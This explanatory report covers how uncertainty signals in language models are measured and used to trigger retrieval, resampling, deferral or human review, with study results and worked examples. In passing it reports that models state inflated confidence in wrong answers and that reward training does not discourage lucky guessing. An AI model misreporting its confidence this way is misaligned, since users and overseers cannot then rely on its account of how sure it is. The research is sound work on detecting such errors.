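# What a system can do when a language model is unsure: looking things up, trying again, or asking a person

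## What are the signs that a model is unsure, and what can a system do about them?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on such models, as do coding tools, search assistants and software that turns a researcher's question into a database query. The models make mistakes in fluent, confident prose, so a reader usually cannot tell a wrong answer by its tone. But the software around the model can compute some numbers, during writing or just afterwards, that tend to rise when the output is likely to be wrong. A developer can build a system that monitors these numbers and intervenes before the answer reaches the user.

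Such a number is called an uncertainty signal. A trigger is the rule, usually a threshold, that turns the signal into a decision. An intervention is whatever the system does once a trigger fires. This report calls a model "unsure" when its signal is high, without making any claim about what the model feels or knows.

### How a model writes, and what entropy measures

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) uses the example of a question about the capital of Scotland. Because of the random draws alone, one run might answer "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh", another "It is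 Edinburgh", and a third, wrongly, "Glasgow". Developers can adjust the randomness with a setting called temperature. A high temperature evens out the probabilities, and a low one favours the most likely token.

Entropy puts a number on how widely the probability is spread. For options with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and the unit is the bit. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Scotland is", and only four continuations have any probability worth counting. In a peaked distribution, Edinburgh has 0.97 and Glasgow, Aberdeen and Dundee have 0.01 each. Edinburgh contributes 0.97 × 0.044, or about 0.04 bits, and each of the others contributes 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.07, for a total of 0.24 bits. In a flat distribution all four cities have 0.25, each contributes 0.25 × 2, and the total is 2 bits, the most that four options can give. Raising 2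 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of options: about 1.2 in the peaked case and exactly 4 in the flat one.

Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Its weakness is that it can be high even when the possible answers agree. At the start of an answer, for example, the model might split its probability between "The", "It" and "Edinburgh", though all three openings lead to the same city.

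### Where the signals come from

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, sorts methods for estimating uncertainty into four groups by the source of the signal: token probabilities, agreement among several outputs, the model's internal states, and the model's own check of its answer.

Token probabilities take the least extra computation of these signs, because the model has to compute them anyway. A system can measure the entropy at each token, or multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer and treat a low product as a warning. Long answers get low products just because they have more tokens, so most methods average over the length, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Token probabilities also still depend on how the answer is worded. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes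 token-level probability as a mixture of linguistic variation and real uncertainty about meaning.

A system can read these probabilities only if the company that runs the model provides them, and the large companies often do not. A reply to J_Kvt in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, confirms that Gemini 3 models no longer return them and that this is intentional. Anthropic offers an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude, but according to its documentation, *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)*, the interface ignores requests for the probabilities and always leaves the field for them empty. OpenAI's position is less clear. One of its error messages reads "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", but developers posting in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got some probabilities from models between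 GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 with the reasoning step switched off. Much of the research on token entropy therefore applies most directly to open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run.

Verbalized confidence doesn't require access to token probabilities. The system asks the model something like "On a scale from 0% to 100%, how certain are you?" and reads the reply. This uses a few extra tokens and works with any model that returns text. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that models tend to give high, round figures, and that the training that makes them agreeable to users may make this worse. A hybrid method shows the model its own proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and takes the probability of the token "True" as the confidence, so it does require token probabilities.

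The third approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. For multiple-choice questions or sums, counting the matching answers is enough. Free-text answers can differ in wording but mean the same thing, and semantic entropy addresses this by grouping them by meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) draw ten answers to a question and compare their meanings with a language model or a smaller purpose-built tool. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. The entropy over the groups is the signal of uncertainty.

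The answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are three different strings, with an entropy of 1.58 bits if each appears equally often. They all mean the same thing, so their semantic entropy is zero. When asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, the same model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong. These answers differ by only one letter but mean different things, so an even split between them gives one bit of semantic entropy. Farquhar's team also built a version that uses only the share of answers in each group, so it works with models that return only text.

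The tool that groups the answers can misjudge whether they mean the same thing. When one model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it answered 1 October 1998 twice and just 1998 once. The grouping step treated the date and the year as different answers and flagged a correct reply as doubtful. More sampling also won't reveal a popular misconception that the model learned in training, because the model will repeat it in every sample and the entropy will be zero.

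A probe is a small classifier that predicts, without sampling, whether the model's current answer is true. Researchers train it on the model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers the network computes between the input text and the output probabilities, usually with examples of right and wrong answers. A probe is quick enough to run at every step of a task. But it requires access to the inside of the model, and it can get worse when questions differ from those in its training data, as happened with the trained classifier that Farquhar and colleagues used for comparison.

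| Signal | What the system reads | Access | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability and entropy | Probabilities of the tokens as the model writes | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Verbalized confidence | A figure or phrase the model writes on request | Text only | A few tokens |
| Agreement among samples, including semantic entropy | Several answers to one question | Text only | One full generation per sample, plus the comparison |
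| Probe | Hidden states | The model's internals | Little at run time; training beforehand |

### Ranking well and being right about the odds

Researchers grade a signal on two properties that are easy to confuse. The first, calibration, is how closely stated confidence matches the share of right answers. If a signal is well calibrated, 80 percent of the answers that come with 80 percent confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, where zero is perfect. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers.

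AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a signal marks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. It depends only on the order of the signal's values, not on the values themselves. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A model's confidence can rank its answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model gives ten answers, five right and five wrong, with 97 percent confidence in each right answer and 93 percent in each wrong one. In all 25 pairings of a right answer with a wrong one, the right one has the higher confidence, so the AUROC is 1. Yet the average confidence is 95 percent, and only half the answers are right. A system that intervenes when confidence falls below 80 percent would never intervene, but with a threshold of 95 percent it would catch all five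 errors and leave the right answers alone. If the model instead gave all ten answers 50 percent confidence, its calibration would be perfect, but the system couldn't use confidence to decide which answers to act on.

*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder case in real measurements. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on two sets of mathematics problems, using agreement among the model's samples as the confidence. This confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well on both sets, with an AUROC of 0.824 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 0.828 on MATH, which draws on competitions. But the calibration error was 0.031 on GSM8K and 0.182 on MATH, meaning that the confidence differed from the actual accuracy by about 3 percentage points on the school problems and about 18 on the competition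 problems.

For a system that has to act, ranking matters more than calibration, provided that someone sets the threshold using data from the same model and task. A threshold borrowed from another task can fail even when the signal is good. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that act on uncertainty, reports that among methods for choosing between several attempts at one problem, those with good overall calibration are often poor at telling the right attempt from the wrong ones.

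### What the doubt is about

A high signal carries no label with its cause, and the cause decides what would help.

Sometimes the request is ambiguous. When Nan's team repeatedly asked a model who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, it sometimes named Robert Borden and sometimes Arthur Meighen. According to its responses, Borden served until July, when Meighen took office. The model had the facts, but the question has two good answers, and only the person who asked can choose between them.

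Sometimes a model is unsure because it lacks knowledge. Nan and colleagues also sampled ten answers to a multiple-choice question about the energy changes in a battery-powered flashlight. Five started correctly from chemical energy and five from electrical energy. The question is clear enough, but half of the answers missed the fact that a battery stores chemical energy, which a textbook page would supply.

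A model's reasoning can also be unstable, so that its work comes out differently each time even when the request is clear. *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (Ziletti and D'Ambrosi, 2026) studies this at the drug company Bayer, where models translate epidemiologists' questions into SQL, the language of database queries. The question "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?" is ambiguous, since "over 18" could refer to age now or age at diagnosis. If the system settles on age at first diagnosis, and the model then writes three queries for that reading that return three different counts, the wording of the question can't explain the difference.

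The method turns this into two scores. The system writes out three readings of the question, generates three queries for each, runs all nine and compares the results. The ambiguity score is the spread among the readings, and the instability score is the spread among results that remains after accounting for the readings. When both scores are low, the system answers. High ambiguity calls for a clarifying question, and high instability calls for a review of the generated query. When both are high, both steps are called for. In a test close to real use, with 109 questions, five models and four set-ups, the error rate was 1.5 percent when both scores were low, 3.3 percent when only ambiguity was high, 3.8 percent when only instability was high, and 8.9 percent when both were high.

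That instability score does not separate missing knowledge from shaky reasoning, because either can make answers vary. A simple test can separate them if documents containing the answer are available. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses this test to build ConfuseBench, a benchmark of 650 cases. The researchers give the model the documents that contain the answer. If it still fails, they attribute the failure to limited ability. If it succeeds, but fails once they remove some of the documents, they classify the case as missing documents. They classify a case as ambiguous if the model fails on the vague wording and succeeds after a clarification. The remedies are longer reasoning or a larger model for limited ability, retrieval for missing documents, and a question to the user for ambiguity.

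Models are bad at making this diagnosis themselves. Liu's team asked six models, all from 2024 or earlier, to pick the remedy. The best, Qwen2.5-72B, matched the true cause in 55 percent of cases and GPT-4o in 49 percent, while choosing "ambiguous" every time would have scored about 38 percent. Most of the errors came from wrongly labelling a request ambiguous. Llama-3-70B recognised 97 percent of the ambiguous requests, but only 12 percent of the cases with missing documents and 2 percent of those beyond its ability, because it attributed nearly everything to the user's wording. In one of the paper's examples, a model receives a clear request for the best yoga class in New York along with a stray document about classes in London, and might ask whether the user means London. Newer models may well do better, but a system that lets the model choose its own remedy will probably still ask some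 needless questions.

### The loop

Nearly all of these systems run the same cycle. The system measures a signal and acts if the signal exceeds a threshold. It then adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there.

UnCert-CoT, a code-generation method from Zhang and colleagues, measures the model's uncertainty each time it begins a new line of code. The system checks either the entropy at the first token after the indentation or the gap in probability between the leading candidates for that token. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the system has the model reason in words before writing code based on that reasoning. Otherwise, the model writes the line directly.

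Most of the research is on three interventions. Retrieval searches documents or the web and adds what it finds to the model's text. Resampling generates an answer or a step again, with the same or a changed prompt. Human review pauses the work so that a person can answer a question, approve an action or take over. A system can also hand the step to a stronger model or abstain (decline to give a definite answer).

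The threshold for stepping in affects both how many correct answers a system interrupts and how many errors it misses. Nan's team set theirs at 0.89, on the entropy of ten answers, because that excluded the confident cases and kept enough uncertain ones to study. That is sensible for an experiment but doesn't show where a product should set its threshold. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi split their two scores at the median, which marks half of all queries as high on each score, however good the model is. Their models were right about 96 percent of the time. A system that stepped in whenever either score was high would have interrupted 1,551 correct answers to catch 87 wrong ones. Sending a person only the cases where both scores were high would have reduced that to 492 correct answers and 48 wrong ones, but missed the other 47 errors.

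Adding retrieved material to the prompt also changes the signal. When Ziletti and D'Ambrosi did this, the instability score fell for wrong answers as well as correct ones. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS, the median score on wrong answers dropped from 0.296 to 0.025. A system that measured instability again after retrieval would often get a low score for answers that were still wrong.

A system can check for uncertainty and act on it before, during or after generation. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) argues for estimating confidence before the model writes anything, whereas more common methods need an answer to examine. An early check can avoid generating an answer that is likely to fail, but it has only the question to go on. UnCert-CoT checks during generation, when a correction can still change the rest of the answer. Semantic entropy is measured after the system has generated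 ten answers, and the user waits while the system compares them.

### From a score to a control

For years, systems mostly used these signals to attach a confidence score to a finished answer, leaving the reader to decide what to do with it. A January 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues describes a shift towards using uncertainty to steer the system while it works. They attribute the shift mostly to the tasks. In a long chain of reasoning, one early mistake can ruin everything after it, and a low score at the end comes too late to correct it. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task in steps with tools, has to decide at each step whether to rely on what it has, call a tool or ask a person. A single score on the final text doesn't help with those decisions.

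The survey's tables list each method's uncertainty signal and what it controls. When several attempts disagree, one method weights each attempt's vote by its average token probability. Another, UALA, has an agent draft an answer first and call a search tool only if the uncertainty is above a threshold. Others monitor uncertainty at each reasoning step and return to the last point where it was low. The survey also describes a progression in how agents respond to doubt, from declining to answer, to identifying the kind of doubt, to learning which question would reduce it most.

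This account simplifies the history a little. Farquhar and colleagues had already suggested in 2024 that a system could use semantic entropy to refuse a question or add a search, so the idea of acting on the score is older than the label. The survey also reviews other people's work and includes no large experiments of its own to compare the methods. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the main gap, which is that standard benchmarks mostly test whether a signal detects errors and seldom test whether acting on it improves the result.

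A system may be able to tell that a model is likely to be wrong without being able to improve the answer. Lin and colleagues adopt a measure called the intervention advantage, which is how much better the outcome would be if the system stepped in now than if it let the model carry on. A signal might pick out every question the model will get wrong, but the advantage would still be zero wherever no search, second attempt or available person could supply the answer.

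## How well do these signals predict a mistake?

In some tasks, signals from even recent models barely separate wrong answers from right ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) analyses a puzzle that a person and a model solve together. The person sees a pattern of four pieces and describes them one at a time. The model has to pick out the right piece from 24, many of them similar, and place it, using a description such as "the pink piece". The researchers separately asked the model for the percentage chance that each piece was the one the person meant, and computed the entropy of those percentages, which they call belief entropy.

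For GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, belief entropy separated wrong placements from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.66. Flagging every placement with above-median entropy would catch 57 to 68 percent of the wrong ones but also 41 to 48 percent of the right ones, compared with half of each if placements were flagged by coin flip.

Token probabilities were no better at separating GPT-4.1's correct placements from its incorrect ones than the percentages the model stated when asked. The AUROC was 0.644 for the token probabilities and 0.648 for the stated percentages. The stated percentages were far better calibrated. The model got 53 percent of its 554 placements right, and its stated percentages averaged 55 percent, while the probability of the token naming the chosen piece averaged 0.97. However, a trigger with a well-chosen threshold would gain almost nothing from the better calibration.

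Poelitz and colleagues also tested how much the signal would help people. They showed 210 people recorded exchanges, in most cases without the model's board, and asked whether they would accept each placement. When the model's message described the piece it had placed, people accepted 79 percent of the right placements and 57 percent of the wrong ones. For another group, the researchers, who knew the answers, added an expression of doubt to about half of the wrong placements. That group accepted only 36 percent of the wrong placements but still accepted 74 percent of the right ones.

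A real system doesn't know which placements are right, so another group saw the same expression of doubt wherever belief entropy was high. These people accepted 60 percent of the right placements and 50 percent of the wrong ones, and were worse at telling the two apart than people who saw the description with no doubt added. Each group had only about 42 people, and the exchanges were harder than average, with 36 percent of placements right. On those exchanges, the model's stated percentages ranked its placements no better than chance, which would explain why the warnings didn't help.

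### Why verbalized confidence stays near the top of the scale

Models often state high confidence in wrong answers. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked the reasoning model Qwen3-14B which UK city was the first European City of Culture. It answered York with a confidence of 85, but the right answer is Glasgow. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the model was right about 7 percent of the time, and its stated confidence was about 66 percentage points too high on average (a calibration error of 0.66).

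Training partly explains why models overstate their confidence. Companies often train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and declining to answer gets no more than a mistake. This reward doesn't encourage the model to state lower confidence when it is likely to be wrong.

The training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant also contributes to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used multiple-choice exam questions to compare six open-weight models before and after this training. On average, the training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and calibration error by 13 points. The researchers then showed each model the same answer both as its own reply and as the user's. The models' confidence averaged 16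 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers asked for it. A developer can therefore present the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence figure, which reduced calibration error by 10 to 26 points on average in these tests.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the cause of overconfidence inside two small models. They took cases in which a model had given a wrong answer with high confidence, substituted the right answer, and compared the internal computations. They found that a small group of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, raised the stated confidence. Adjusting those components while Qwen2.5-3B produced its confidence figure reduced its calibration error on one set of questions from 0.49 to 0.11. This corrects figures that are too high overall, but lowering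 them all wouldn't improve the ranking of answers by confidence, which a trigger depends on.

Reasoning before answering can make a model's confidence less reliable, including confidence taken from token probabilities. Once a model has written an argument for option C, the letter C becomes a very likely next token, whether or not the argument is sound. In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) measured this in seven older models on more than 15,000 exam questions. All seven gave their chosen option a higher probability after reasoning, and the rise was larger when the option was wrong. Calibration got worse in five models. It improved in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, partly because reasoning led them to better answers. On questions where reasoning didn't change the answer, calibration error rose in all seven.

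In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested nine reasoning models by sending eight challenges in a row after a correct answer, such as "Are you sure?" or "Most people disagree with this." They measured confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in the final answer. These scores bunched together much as verbalized confidence scores do, averaging 93.5 percent with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Their correlation with correctness was 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero, and their AUROC was 0.57.

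Li and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence brought on by long reasoning, but poor ranking may be a better description. In the part of the study that fed the scores back to GPT-5.1, the model was right about 98 percent of the time, so an average confidence of 93.5 percent was not too high. The scores differed too little to be useful. Adding them to the conversation had helped older models, but GPT-5.1 was right 98.3 percent of the time with them, compared with 98.5 percent without any scores and 98.9 percent with random ones.

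### Writing doubt into the model's text

In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence drops when it makes a mistake. The study used four open-weight, non-reasoning models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. The models solved school and competition mathematics problems, and after each step they wrote two percentages, one for their confidence in that step and one for their confidence in the whole solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first wrong step in 2,017 flawed solutions. When Theron checked Claude on a benchmark with known error positions, it found the exact step in 85 percent of the flawed solutions.

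The percentages hardly changed, averaging between 95 and 99.9 percent at the first wrong step, depending on the model. The figure for the whole solution dropped by ten points or more at 9 percent of Llama's errors and at fewer than 2 percent of the other models' errors. When Theron compared steps at the same position, the AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.56. Treating later steps as more doubtful would have given an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74, because a solution that has gone wrong usually stays wrong.

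Theron then cut the solutions off just after the first wrong step, replaced both percentages with either 95 or 10 percent, and let the model continue. Some of the 10 percent runs also included an instruction to re-examine earlier steps whenever the figure for the whole solution was below 50 percent. In another version, Theron kept the model's own percentages and added a sentence beginning with "Wait". The table shows the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer, including some that started from correct steps.

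| Model | Wrong step, 95% tag | Wrong step, 10% tag | Wrong step, 10% tag and instruction | Wrong step, "Wait" sentence | Correct step, 95% tag | Correct step, 10% tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 27.5 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 92.6 | 89.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 20.8 | 32.5 | 35.2 | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7 | 8.4 | 9.4 | 13.3 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| Phi-4 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 93.8 | 75.7 |

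All four models repaired more errors after a 10 percent tag than after a 95 percent tag, even though they almost never wrote a low figure themselves. The tag did not indicate what the mistake was. But the models reacted to it just as readily when there was no mistake. With the added instruction, Llama showed signs of rechecking in about 92 percent of continuations, whether the step before the tag was wrong or right. When the step was right, Llama then succeeded 53 percent of the time with the 10 percent tag and 76 percent of the time with the 95 percent tag. Whether a low tag helps overall depends on how often the trigger picks a step that is wrong.

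The "Wait" sentence worked better than the 10 percent tag alone in every model. It named the wrong step, for example "Wait, I think Step 4 contains an error", so it told the model both that there was a mistake and where it was. Adding the instruction to the 10 percent tag brought Qwen, Llama and Phi-4 close to the same results. Theron didn't try the sentence after correct steps, so the experiment can't show how much correct work it would spoil.

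### What the signals cost

Token probabilities take almost no extra computation, while semantic entropy multiplies the computation needed for an answer. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares methods across 12 models that handle both images and text. It puts verbalized confidence at 1 unit of computation and semantic entropy at 6 units with five samples and 11 with ten. A system can generate the samples at the same time, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. A reasoning model also generates a separate chain of reasoning for each sample.

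Token probabilities take the least extra computation of these signals, but many commercial interfaces withhold them. Poelitz and colleagues got none from GPT-5 or GPT-5.5 in their set-up. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, point out that signals computed from the text alone are then often the only option. Developers using such an interface mostly have to choose between asking the model for a confidence figure and paying for more samples.

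### Where the signals do better

Wang and Zhang's own results are much more encouraging than those from the puzzle. They compared 24 text-only methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, using 500 questions from each of four datasets. On the three datasets with open-ended questions, four methods that asked the model for its confidence once had average AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.77. The weakest method inferred a confidence score from hedging phrases such as "I am not very sure". The best method asked the model to list several candidate answers, along with "None of the above", and divide 100 percent among them.

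Asking each question five times and combining the replies raised the averages to between 0.79 and 0.83. The researchers grouped answers with the same meaning and averaged the stated confidence in each group. Verbalized confidence can therefore be a fairly good signal on factual questions, but reaching this level takes as much computation as other sampling methods.

Semantic entropy also beats chance in most tests, but its AUROC varies so much that a developer can't assume a result from one task will hold for another. On Wang and Zhang's trivia questions, it scored 0.81 for Qwen3-4B and 0.82 for Qwen3-30B, but 0.73 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.71 for GPT-5-mini, the two most accurate models. The signal isn't always weaker for a stronger model, since it scored 0.82 for DeepSeek on questions that required combining several facts. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*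 (2026) reports 0.61 to 0.75 for answers by GPT-4.1, depending on the dataset. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), semantic entropy scored 0.70 on one dataset and 0.46 on another, which is no better than guessing.

Sampling most clearly outperforms other signals on long, open-ended answers. In the comparison of 12 models that handle images and text, methods that compare the meaning of several samples were best at separating correct answers of this kind from incorrect ones, while the models' stated confidence was close to chance.

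Probes, which require access to a model's hidden states, have also done well in recent tests. Xi and colleagues trained one on answers to 10,000 trivia questions. It used the hidden state from just after the model finished reasoning and before it wrote its answer. They compared the probe with verbalized confidence in two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, on four sets of factual questions. The probe ranked answers better and was better calibrated in every comparison. On one set not used in training, its AUROC for Qwen was 0.91, against 0.81 for verbalized confidence, and its calibration error was 0.014, against 0.529. The probe still gave the wrong answer about York a score of 66 percent.

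Much of the probe's success came from separating questions the model could answer from questions it couldn't. When the researchers compared right and wrong answers to the same question, the AUROC fell to about 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for Ministral. The probe is therefore more useful for deciding whether to intervene than for choosing among several attempts. This difference may help explain why factual question sets give better results than the puzzle. They mix facts a model has learned thoroughly with facts that were rare in its training data, which are relatively easy to tell apart.

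The gain from a probe depends on the task and on what it is compared with. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes beat the AUROC of verbalized confidence by 0.09 to 0.15 in factual recall and logical reasoning, and by less in mathematics. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 on a model with 4 billion parameters, but a classifier that used only features of the written text reached 0.78. Even a developer with access to the hidden states might reasonably try the text classifier first.

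A company can also do the heavy computation during training, so that the finished model states a better confidence figure with little extra work. Xi and colleagues replaced the confidence figures in Qwen's sample answers with the probe's scores and trained a new version of the model on them. On the three question sets not used in its training, the AUROC of its verbalized confidence rose from 0.72 to 0.78, and its calibration error fell from 0.54 to 0.11. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to state an uncertainty that matched a score computed from several samples. The AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.82 on the kinds of factual questions used in training, but only from 0.54 to 0.67 on school mathematics, which was new to this training.

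### Errors made with high confidence

Even good signals miss errors that look the same as right answers. In the puzzle study, when Poelitz and colleagues made the instructions vaguer, the error rate rose from 0 to 77 percent and belief entropy rose with it, from the equivalent of about 4 equally likely pieces to about 16. But when they kept the instructions the same and filled the board with look-alikes, the error rate rose from 19 to 50 percent and the entropy barely changed. The model often moved its highest percentage, nearly unchanged, from the right piece to a wrong one that resembled it, rather than spreading its percentages over the similar pieces.

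Xi and colleagues found a similar blind spot in multiple-choice questions. They asked Qwen3-14B each question four times, with the options in a different order each time. When the model chose the same wrong answer in every order, all the confidence measures they tested stayed high, with averages between 0.65 and 0.89. The probe averaged 0.67, and the versions of the model trained on its scores did not detect these errors either. Because a trigger depends only on the signal, it lets these errors through along with correct answers that have the same score.

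## When does interrupting a model help, and when does it do harm?

Any trigger will interrupt some right answers, because even a fairly good signal marks some of them as doubtful. Often this does little damage. If the system searches the web and finds a page that confirms the answer, the user loses a second or two. But if it finds a misleading page, the model may replace a right answer with a wrong one. The basic rule is therefore to intervene when the expected benefit of repairing errors exceeds the expected harm of spoiling right answers plus the money, delay and people's time required.

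### Chow's rule

The classic version of this rule covers a system whose only alternative to answering is to decline. It comes from Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and declining costs c, some amount below one half. If the system's best answer has a probability m of being right, answering has an expected cost of 1 − m. Declining is cheaper when 1 − m is greater than c, so the system should decline when

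m < 1 − c

With c = 0.2, one wrong answer is as bad as five refusals, and the system answers whenever m is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this value to show that the system only needs to know whether m is above 0.8, so it makes no difference whether m is 0.88 or 0.96. The threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a refusal, not on the model. If a wrong answer were as bad as fifty refusals, c would be 0.02 and the system would answer only when m is above 0.98.

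Chow's rule depends on m being the true probability. The model in the earlier example is 97 percent confident in its five right answers and 93 percent confident in its five wrong ones. With c = 0.2, the rule would let all ten through, for a total penalty of 5. Declining the five less confident answers would have reduced the penalty to 1. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data.

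### The same risk can call for different actions

Declining to answer carries the same penalty whatever the question, but the benefit of other interventions can vary even between cases with the same risk of error. Lin and colleagues measure this benefit as intervention advantage. They compare an agent that opens the wrong file, which it can easily undo, with one that sends an email to the wrong recipient, which it can't. They treat Chow's rule as a special case in which the benefit of intervening always rises with the risk of error. Where that isn't true, a threshold on risk will trigger intervention in some of the wrong cases.

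*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) shows that a system should pass a case from a cheap model to an expensive one when the expensive model's chance of being right exceeds the cheap model's by more than the extra cost. Suppose the cheap model has a 40 percent chance of being right on each of two questions, while the expensive model has a 90 percent chance on the first and a 35 percent chance on the second. A threshold on the cheap model's confidence treats the two questions alike, although passing the second to the expensive model lowers the chance of a right answer.

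Such a threshold works well if the second model is about equally reliable on all cases. It can fail if the second model is a specialist, if some cases are so badly labelled that neither model can do better than chance, or if new cases differ from the training data. The same comparison applies when a person gives the second opinion.

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared three options for an agent in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks: letting the agent carry on, handing over to an idealised expert, or quitting. They replayed the agent's run to a given point and tried each option from there. At points where the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best 46 percent of the time and quitting 48 percent. Cases where handing over was best and cases where quitting was best were mixed together all along the risk scale, so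 no threshold could separate them.

The researchers then trained two versions of the same controller on the same inputs, one to predict failure and the other to predict how well a handover would turn out. On a scale where quitting scores 0, the first fell short of the best option by an average of 0.51 and the second by 0.09.

They also ran a live test on 300 new tasks, in which much smaller models could hand tasks over to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A trigger based on the risk of failure handed over 48 percent of the tasks, and 37 percent of all tasks succeeded. A controller trained on the outcomes of handovers handed over 35 percent, and 45 percent of all tasks succeeded. Handing over every task gave a success rate of 40 percent.

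This kind of training requires running each option from the same point, which roughly doubles the computation for that part of the run. It helps only if the intervention itself is useful. On two sets of reasoning questions, where the intervention was to have the same model check its own answer, the gains were small, and on one set they were too small to distinguish from zero.

### Counting repaired and spoiled answers

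A developer can find out whether an intervention helps by running the same tasks with and without it. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) sorts the results into four outcomes.

| | Fails with intervention | Succeeds with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails without** | A: still wrong | C: recovered |
| **Succeeds without** | B: disrupted | D: still right |

The intervention changes the number of successful tasks from B + D to C + D, a difference of C − B. Tasks with the same outcome both times don't affect this difference.

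To turn counts into rates, let N be the number of tasks and p the failure rate without intervention, (A + C)/N. The recovery rate r is the share of failures that the intervention turns into successes, C/(A + C). The disruption rate d is the share of successes that it turns into failures, B/(B + D). Then C/N equals p·r, B/N equals (1 − p)·d, and

change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d

This is positive when p·r is greater than (1 − p)·d, which rearranges to

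p > d/(r + d)

If an intervention is as likely to rescue a run that would have failed as to derail one that would have succeeded, it helps overall only when the model fails more than half the time. If it is three times as likely to rescue as to derail, the threshold falls to 25 percent. A good model is therefore hard to help, because most interventions would fall on runs that were going to succeed anyway.

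In an invented example, a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. Its trigger flags 120 of the wrong answers and 360 of the right ones. The intervention repairs 40 percent of the flagged wrong answers (48) and spoils 10 percent of the flagged right ones (36), for a net gain of 12 right answers. If it spoils 15 percent instead (54), the system has a net loss of 6.

In the formula, the failure rate p is 20 percent. In the first case, r is 48/200, or 24 percent, and d is 36/800, or 4.5 percent, so the intervention helps overall when the failure rate is above about 16 percent. In the second case, d is 6.75 percent and that threshold rises to about 22 percent, just above the actual failure rate.

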